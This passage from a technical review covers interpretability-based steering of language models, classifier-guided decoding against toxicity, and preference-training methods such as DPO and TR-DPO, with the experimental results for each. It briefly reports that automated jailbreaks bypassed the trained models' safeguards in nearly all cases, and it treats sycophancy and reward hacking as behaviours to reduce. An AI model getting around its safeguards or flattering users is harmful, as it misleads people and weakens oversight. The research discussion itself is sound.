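| Transcoder | 26.8% | 13.1 points |
| Crosscoder | 34.5% | 14.9 points |
| S2S | 49.5% | 16.7 points |

Kaneko and colleagues acknowledge that the link measure overlaps with what S2S trains for, so the steering results are better evidence. Learning links during training seems to help, but it improves steering much less than it improves the concentration of links. They didn't include flow graphs in the comparison.

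### Suppressing and promoting a theme

For their own steering experiments, Laptev and colleagues began with suppression. They chose ten features about physics by hand from Neuronpedia, built flow graphs from them, and kept the related features whose descriptions stayed on topic. Gemma 2 2B then continued the prompt "I think that the biggest problem of contemporary theoretical physics is". For a feature with strength a and decoder column d, the intervention changes the hidden state h to:

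h + (r − 1)ad

Setting r to 1 changes nothing, 0 removes the feature, and a negative value pushes the hidden state in the opposite direction. GPT-4o mini rated each text for coherence and topic presence. The final score was (1 − topic presence) × coherence, with both ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. A text with a topic rating of 0.2 and a coherence of 0.8 would score 0.64, while gibberish with a coherence of 0.2 could score no more than 0.2.

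Changing the flow graph's features in every layer up to a chosen point suppressed the topic better than changing them in a single layer or changing only the original ten features. The results also depended less on the value of r. Laptev and colleagues argue that several small changes avoid pushing a hidden state far from its normal range, as one large change can. They also suggest that removing a topic early could allow later layers to restore ordinary language.

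The number of features could also explain the result, because the flow graph added features as well as layers, and the group had no control with the same number of features chosen some other way. The suppression test also used only one theme and one prompt, and the researchers used their own judgement to choose which features to include.

To promote a theme, the group took four features from layer 12, for anger, mental health, weddings and religion, that *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, 2024) had used for steering. The group added multiples of the decoder columns from each flow graph to the hidden state at every token. In some versions the strength declined with depth. One version multiplied it by e^(−0.05l) at layer l, so the strength at layer 10 was about 61% of the strength at layer 0.

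Steering many layers usually made the theme stronger but could make the text less coherent. The results may differ from those for suppression because suppression changes a hidden state in proportion to how active the feature already is, so it does nothing where the feature is inactive, while promotion adds vectors to every token. In a separate, lightly tuned test on the theme of research methods, intervening at layer 5 worked best, even though the original features all came from layer 12 or later. A flow graph can therefore help identify useful places to intervene that a search for features by topic would miss.

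### The London feature

Laptev and colleagues also propose that flow graphs can explain unexpected steering results. When Chalnev and colleagues tried to make Gemma write about London, their method at very high strength produced text entirely about fashion shows and art exhibitions there. The flow graph for the London feature, 12/res/14455, contains fashion-related features in earlier layers and one about conferences in layer 17. Laptev and colleagues suggest that the London feature inherited some of this meaning.

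This is an interesting suggestion, but it isn't proven. The group built the graph when the fashion texts were already known, and didn't test whether removing the fashion features would prevent such texts. The graph also starts from the London feature's own decoder column, while the texts came from a vector built with SAE-TS. This method, by Chalnev and colleagues, learns how added vectors affect the features that appear in the generated text, and builds a vector that should raise the target feature with few side effects. Steering with the decoder column produced no mentions of London, even at high strength.

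A feature's effect can differ from what activates it. Another feature in the same study responded to months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", but steering with it made the model write the digits of years.

### Is multi-layer steering better than simpler methods?

Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026) extended flow graphs with activation data in *CircuitSteer*. They linked features in different layers only if both were active on the same text and their decoder columns had a cosine similarity above 0.10. They kept the links that were more common in examples of an unwanted behaviour, then averaged the decoder columns in each layer to make steering vectors. They tested the method on toxicity, anger and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), using four datasets and two models.

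CircuitSteer was the only one of nine methods to reduce the behaviour in all eight settings while keeping perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts text, within a chosen range, but it gave the largest reduction in only three. Steering a single layer was sometimes as good or better. On sycophancy in Llama, single-layer steering reduced the behaviour by 0.193, compared with 0.128 for the full method, and changed perplexity less. On sycophancy in Gemma, only the full method worked. These results don't support the paper's claim that coordination across layers is always necessary.

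*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) reports that, in initial experiments on promoting concepts with ordinary SAEs, steering one layer balanced fluency and the desired concept better than steering several. Laptev and colleagues also found that coherence declined when they promoted concepts.

Laptev and colleagues compared their method only with steering the original features, so their results don't show how it compares with simpler approaches. One such approach subtracts the average hidden state on unwanted examples from the average on wanted ones, and adds the difference while the model runs. Chalnev and colleagues tested this on nine topics, and it averaged 0.217 on their combined topic and coherence score, against 0.129 for an SAE feature's decoder column. SAE-TS averaged 0.360, so an SAE can be useful for designing a steering vector even when its decoder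 columns steer badly.

Prompting is even simpler, and on AxBench, a steering benchmark that Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025, it worked much better than SAE steering. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that poor feature labels explain part of that result. They labelled features using the tags on Stack Exchange posts and tuned each feature's strength separately. On some subjects, SAE steering then came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, but prompting still did better. They describe steering as "controlled damage" that is less useful in products than for testing whether a feature's label is right. Their results are relevant to flow graphs because the group used Neuronpedia's labels to choose its features.

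The ranking also depends on the task. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports that SAE steering controlled a model's reasoning strategy 15% better on average than ordinary steering vectors and usually better than prompting. In *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025), average activation differences worked better than SAEs for producing JSON or lowercase text. For step-by-step reasoning, both methods did about as well as prompting with a word such as "Since".

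### An earlier method: guiding text with a classifier

Before its work on SAEs, the group controlled text without changing hidden states at all. Sitdikov, Balagansky and colleagues (2022), in *Classifiers are Better Experts for Controllable Text Generation*, a paper that Gavrilov co-authored, used an ordinary text classifier to adjust the model's choice of next token. The method, CAIF, takes the 100 most likely tokens, adds each one to the text so far, and runs the classifier on the results. If p is a token's original probability and c is the classifier's probability that the text is toxic, the token's new weight is:

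p × c^α

A negative α steers the model away from toxicity. Suppose token A has a probability of 0.6 and a toxicity of 0.5, while token B has a probability of 0.4 and a toxicity of 0.1. With α at −1, their weights are 1.2 and 4, so the model would choose B about 77% of the time. With α at −5, the value used in the main toxicity test, it would almost always choose B. CAIF then samples from the 20 tokens with the highest weights.

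Sitdikov and colleagues compared CAIF with three earlier methods on GPT-2 Large. PPLM uses a classifier to adjust hidden states, GeDi uses a second language model as the classifier, and DExperts uses two extra language models, one for wanted text and one for unwanted text. The test had 10,000 non-toxic prompts with 25 continuations each. A different classifier from the one guiding CAIF judged toxicity:

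| Method | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 43.1% | 25.5 |
| PPLM | 40.0% | 32.6 |
| GeDi | 11.2% | 60.0 |
| DExperts | 7.5% | 32.4 |
| DExperts, sampling from 20 tokens | 6.4% | 20.2 |
| CAIF | 3.3% | 15.0 |

The second DExperts result is the fairest comparison, because sampling from only 20 tokens lowers perplexity by itself. CAIF still did better on both measures. On the most toxic prompts, however, DExperts produced less toxic text than CAIF, with much higher perplexity.

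CAIF needs only a classifier and the model's next-token probabilities, so it doesn't require finding the right features. But it has to run the classifier on many candidates at each step, which made it slower than GeDi and DExperts for longer texts. Guiding only the steps where the model was most uncertain, about half of them, reduced generation time with little loss of quality. The classifier also scores only the property it was trained on, so the guided text can contradict itself. In one example with α at −5, a smaller GPT-2 continued a sentence about a woman's death with "the coroner confirmed that she survived".

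## Which parts of preference training make a difference?

Unlike steering and CAIF, preference training changes a model's weights, and it has many versions. In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) argue that the reference model should be updated during training. A later paper from the same group compares eight direct alignment algorithms under equal conditions, and its results cast some doubt on how much updating the reference model helps.

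### The DPO loss

DPO uses two models: the one in training, πθ, and a frozen reference, πref, usually the SFT model. For a prompt x with a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the margin is:

m = log [πθ(y_w|x) / πref(y_w|x)] − log [πθ(y_l|x) / πref(y_l|x)]

The margin measures how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one. It starts at 0. The loss is:

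L = −log σ(βm)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The smaller the constant β, the further the model can move from the reference before the loss levels off. If β is 0.1, a margin of 30 brings the loss down to about 0.05, and widening the margin further would barely reduce it. If β is 0.01, σ(βm) is only 0.57 at the same margin, so training keeps widening it.

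Two related methods use the same comparison with a reference. IPO (identity preference optimisation) replaces the logistic loss with (m − 1/(2β))², which gives the margin m a fixed target. When β is 0.01, the target is 50, and the loss penalises margins above it. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) scores each answer separately against a common reference point. It is based on an idea from the psychology of decisions, that losses weigh more than equal gains.

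### How a fixed reference could cause overoptimisation

In reinforcement learning, overoptimisation often occurs because the model being trained exploits errors in a reward model. Direct alignment algorithms have no separate reward model, but Rafailov and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained with them also give worse answers when training moves them too far from the reference model.

One possible reason is that the DPO loss depends only on the margin. If the log-probability of the preferred answer falls by 10 and that of the rejected answer falls by 40, the margin is 30, the same as if the first had risen by 30 and the second had not changed. In practice, both probabilities usually fall. Since the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, the lost probability must go to answers outside the data, which no annotator has judged.

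Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that this drift is hard to reverse because the loss flattens. The curvature of the DPO loss depends partly on the factor σ(1 − σ), which peaks at 0.25 when the margin is 0 and falls to about 0.045 when the margin is 30 and β is 0.1. The weight on the pair's gradient also falls, from 0.5 to about 0.047. Copying the current model into the reference resets the margin to 0, which restores both the factor and the weight.

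This is a hypothesis about training dynamics, and the equations don't settle it. A reset makes the slope steeper again, but the loss still depends only on the margin, so both probabilities could start falling again. The argument is weaker for IPO because its loss is a square, and the main part of its curvature does not disappear as the margin approaches the target. A reset in IPO instead moves the target, so with β at 0.01, the model must gain another 50 in margin over its new reference.

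The group first tested a moving reference on a tiny network that could produce only nine sequences. The network learned to imitate three of them and was then trained on a single preference pair. Over 100 runs, ordinary DPO and IPO moved some probability to sequences outside the pair, while a moving reference reduced that probability and raised the probability of the preferred sequence. KTO showed no overoptimisation in this test even with a fixed reference, so the test cannot explain any later gains for KTO.

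### Two ways to move the reference

The group calls its versions Trust Region methods, or TR-DPO, TR-IPO and TR-KTO. The soft update mixes the two models' weights after every training step:

new reference = α × current model + (1 − α) × old reference

The hard update copies the current model into the reference every τ steps. Both add between 3% and 7.5% to training time.

Neither update keeps the final model close to the starting one, because the penalty limits only how far the model moves between updates. With α at 0.8, the original model's share of the reference is 0.03% after five steps. With τ at 32, the model is copied into the reference 14 times during one pass through UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 preference pairs.

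### What the 2024 experiments found

The main tests used two versions of Llama 3 8B. "Base" had learned only to continue text before the group's own fine-tuning, while "Instruct" already followed instructions. On both benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, GPT-4 compared the model's answers with those of another model. The AlpacaEval scores correct for the judge's preference for long answers. All numbers are win rates in per cent:

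| Method | AlpacaEval 2, Base: fixed | Soft | Hard | Arena-Hard, Instruct: fixed | Soft | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2 | 27.3 | 27.7 | 32.6 | 34.7 | 32.4 |
| IPO | 14.4 | 29.5 | 28.1 | 30.5 | 33.8 | 34.5 |
| KTO | 14.2 | 14.7 | 16.5 | 26.4 | 29.2 | 30.9 |

DPO and IPO gained a lot on AlpacaEval, but TR-DPO with hard updates gained nothing on Arena-Hard with the Instruct model. IPO gained more than DPO, although the flattening argument fits IPO less well.

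The group took the fixed-reference scores from a paper by Meng and colleagues, whose set-up it had copied. For its own methods, the group tried many values of α and τ on AlpacaEval itself, and the table uses the best of these for DPO and IPO. Across the values of α, TR-DPO scored from 16.8 to 27.3.

Results on the older Pythia models were less consistent. GPT-4 compared 500 pairs of answers for each setting. On the model with 6.9 billion parameters, the soft version of TR-DPO lost to DPO 35.0% to 40.6% on dialogue and 40.0% to 47.8% on summaries of Reddit posts, and the rest were ties. The hard version won 39.6% to 37.4% on dialogue and 49.4% to 41.0% on summaries. On the model with 12 billion parameters, both versions lost narrowly on summaries.

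The hard version's win on summaries is odd because the reference changed only once, late in training. By the paper's listed settings, training lasted about 573 steps and τ was 512, and the learning rate was down to about an eighth of its peak when the change came. Chance could explain much of the 8-point lead with DPO (about two standard errors), but it is a poor explanation for the 14- and 15-point leads with IPO and KTO on the same task. A theory about a long decline in probabilities doesn't obviously explain such a late effect either.

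The best settings also varied widely. On dialogue with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, updating every 64 steps made all three methods worse, but on AlpacaEval, updating every 32 steps was best for DPO and IPO. TR-KTO beat KTO when τ was 512 but lost 79% of comparisons when τ was 1,024.

A test that varied β gives more direct evidence on overoptimisation. GPT-4 rated answers to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as coherence, helpfulness and harmlessness. At the same KL divergence from the SFT model, the Trust Region versions scored higher, and their peak quality was also higher. Lowering β in ordinary DPO did not achieve this. When the group compared TR-DPO and DPO at equal KL divergence, TR-DPO gave higher probabilities to both the preferred and the rejected answers, which suggests that less probability had shifted to answers outside the data.

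The models that gave better answers were no harder to misuse. Two automated jailbreak methods, which search for prompts that get around a model's safeguards, succeeded in 94% to 100% of cases, whether the reference was fixed or moving.

### A related method, and later use

In March 2024, Kim, Kim and colleagues (*sDPO*) proposed splitting the preference data into parts and training on them in turn, using the model from each stage as the reference for the next. With two stages, a 10.7-billion-parameter model averaged 74.31 on four standard tests, against 72.67 for ordinary DPO. But the first stage used the easier data. When the data was split at random, the average was 72.56, so the order of the data seems to have mattered more than the new reference.

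TR-DPO is now an option in TRL, an open-source library for training language models. This makes the method easy to try, but it is not evidence that the method works better. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, describes its two settings in TRL, a mixing coefficient and an interval between updates.

### Comparing eight algorithms on equal terms

Papers on new algorithms often compare a carefully tuned method with baselines taken from other work. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) examined four differences between methods, giving every method the same data and a similar search over learning rates and β. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days.

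The group first tested whether to run SFT separately from preference training. ORPO and ASFT were designed to combine the two in a single stage, without a reference model. The group removed the SFT part of the loss and ran SFT as a separate first stage. On Llama 3.1 8B, ORPO's AlpacaEval score rose from 14.8 to 24.1, close to DPO's 23.4, while ASFT's rose only from 14.5 to 16.4. In another test, using 5–10% of a set of about 208,000 conversations for the SFT stage was enough for most methods to reach at least 95% of the score they reached with the full set.

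The group also added a tunable parameter, β, to ORPO and ASFT, which had both lacked it. Tuning β added another 3.46 points for ORPO and 8.27 for ASFT. On Reddit summaries, ASFT gained 43.4 points, so a missing parameter can make a method look much worse than it is.

The other two differences concern the loss. Most of the methods score an answer by its probability relative to the reference model. ORPO and ASFT use its odds, p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.8 becomes odds of 4. A pairwise loss then uses only the difference between the two answers' scores, while a pointwise loss pushes one score up and the other down separately. These are the best AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard results for each method on Llama 3.1 8B:

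| Method | Score | Loss | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Relative to reference | Pairwise | 26.8 | 19.0 |
| IPO | Relative to reference | Pairwise | 28.2 | 19.1 |
| SimPO | Probability, no reference | Pairwise | 27.7 | 21.5 |
| ORPO | Odds | Pairwise | 28.3 | 20.9 |
| APO-Zero | Relative to reference | Pointwise | 23.2 | 17.3 |
| NCA | Relative to reference | Pointwise | 23.2 | 15.1 |
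| Cal-DPO | Relative to reference | Pointwise | 23.2 | 15.2 |
| ASFT | Odds | Pointwise | 20.8 | 13.5 |

Every pairwise method beat every pointwise one on both benchmarks. There are 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four, so chance alone would produce this separation about 1.4% of the time. ORPO and ASFT make the clearest comparison because both use odds. Cal-DPO is a less clear case because its loss also contains a pairwise term.

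Mistral 7B showed the same separation between pairwise and pointwise methods, as did Qwen 2.5 14B on mathematics, where the group could check answers without a judge model. Qwen 2.5 14B averaged 31.5% to 32.8% correct with the pairwise methods and about 31% with the pointwise ones. The gap was small or inconsistent for Llama 3.2 3B on general instructions and for Qwen 2.5 7B on mathematics. On Reddit summaries, seven of the eight methods won more than 90% of comparisons and ASFT won 87.2%.

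The paper's claim that the type of score is secondary holds for these eight methods, but not for every possible score. In an extra test on Qwen 2.5 14B, the group used a score from f-DPO, a variant of DPO. The pairwise form again did better, averaging 28.4% against 27.5% for the pointwise form. Both did worse than all eight methods in the main comparison, so a poor score can hurt results more than a pointwise loss does.

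Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) have made their conclusions more careful since the first version of their paper. In that version's abstract, they reported that the changes to ORPO and ASFT made both perform as well as methods like DPO. In the latest version, only ORPO does. The new abstract also includes the mathematics tests and an explanation of why pairwise losses do better.

### Why pairwise losses might do better

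That explanation concerns prompt bias, the tendency of a model to score all the answers to one prompt high and all the answers to another low. Suppose the preferred answer to a prompt scores 5 and the rejected one 3, so the ranking is already right. With β at 1, a pairwise logistic loss pushes the preferred score up and the rejected score down with an equal weight of 0.12, so their average doesn't change. ASFT's pointwise loss pushes the preferred score up with a weight of only 0.007 and the rejected score down with a weight of 0.95. This mostly lowers the average score for that prompt, which doesn't improve the ranking.

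Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that this uses up capacity the model could have spent on pairs it still ranks wrongly. An easy task leaves enough capacity for both, and on a very hard one the model cannot do much about either, so the gap should be widest at medium difficulty. Small networks trained on artificial data fitted this pattern. All the losses were equally accurate without prompt bias. When it was present, pairwise losses were more accurate in networks with three hidden units, but the gap disappeared above four.

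The evidence from real language models is more limited. Prompt bias was higher after pairwise training on Llama 3.1 8B, as the theory predicts, but the results for the 3B model were mixed. The group also had no independent measure of difficulty and inferred which tasks were easy, medium or hard partly from the results it wanted to explain. The theory still needs a test in which someone predicts the gap beforehand.

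### Does TR-DPO's gain survive better tuning?

The controlled comparison does not include the Trust Region methods, but its scores for ordinary DPO and IPO are close to those the 2024 paper reported for the Trust Region versions. With a fixed reference and careful tuning, DPO reached 26.8 on AlpacaEval and IPO 28.2. The 2024 paper had reported 27.7 for TR-DPO and 28.1 for TR-IPO with hard updates, compared with 18.2 for DPO and 14.4 for IPO with a fixed reference. Both papers used 8-billion-parameter Llama models and the same two training sets.

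The match is not exact, because the later paper used Llama 3.1, whose SFT version scored 10.3 instead of 8.5, but that difference is much smaller than the improvement in the baselines. Tuning alone could therefore probably have produced much of TR-DPO's reported gain on this benchmark. The best β for ordinary DPO was only 0.003, which allows the model to move far from its reference, much as repeated updates do.

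There is a mathematical reason to expect some overlap. With a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal model's probability for each answer is the reference probability times exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, with all the probabilities rescaled so they sum to 1. If that model becomes the new reference, the next round multiplies by exp(r/β) again. After i rounds the factor is exp(ir/β), the same as after a single round with a penalty of strength β/i.

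Real training doesn't reach the ideal model, so the route it takes can still affect the result. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests this by dividing β by i in round i while keeping the original reference. This worked better than a constant β but not as well as resetting the reference. The paper suggests that resetting works better because it keeps the model near the answers found to be good in the previous round. The experiment used reinforcement learning, though, and nobody has published the same test for DPO with both versions fully tuned.

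### Moving references in other work

The strongest evidence for updating the reference model during training comes from reinforcement learning. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes long training runs in which the KL penalty came to dominate the loss and updates shrank. Periodically resetting the reference model and the optimiser's stored values let the model keep improving.

In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (November 2026), Huang, Jiang and colleagues prove that a fixed reference can fail badly. They construct a case in which the starting model needs at most about six attempts, on average, to produce a best answer. Ordinary policy-gradient training makes that answer exponentially rare, even as the average reward rises. A penalty for moving away from the starting model does not prevent this, because it has to be weak enough to let the model improve. Resetting the reference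 allows a strong penalty at each stage while still letting the model eventually reach the best answer. The proof covers training on newly generated answers that receive a reward, whereas DPO learns from fixed pairs.

The results for DPO itself are mixed. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) cites M-DPO, a method for which a moving reference worked better than a fixed one. But in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) keep the reference fixed and report better results than TR-DPO. Their method estimates, for each preference pair, whether a slightly higher or lower β would separate the two answers better. In their tests on dialogue, it also improved quality more for a given KL divergence. They agree that a constant penalty is too rigid, but object that TR-DPO updates its reference on a schedule, whether or not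 the model is ready.

*Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that periodically updating the reference model, as TR-DPO does, could leave an image generator unable to produce plausible images, probably because the updates made it drift from the original model faster. The paper's proposed fix still updates the reference model but, unlike TR-DPO, limits how far it can move from the pre-trained model.
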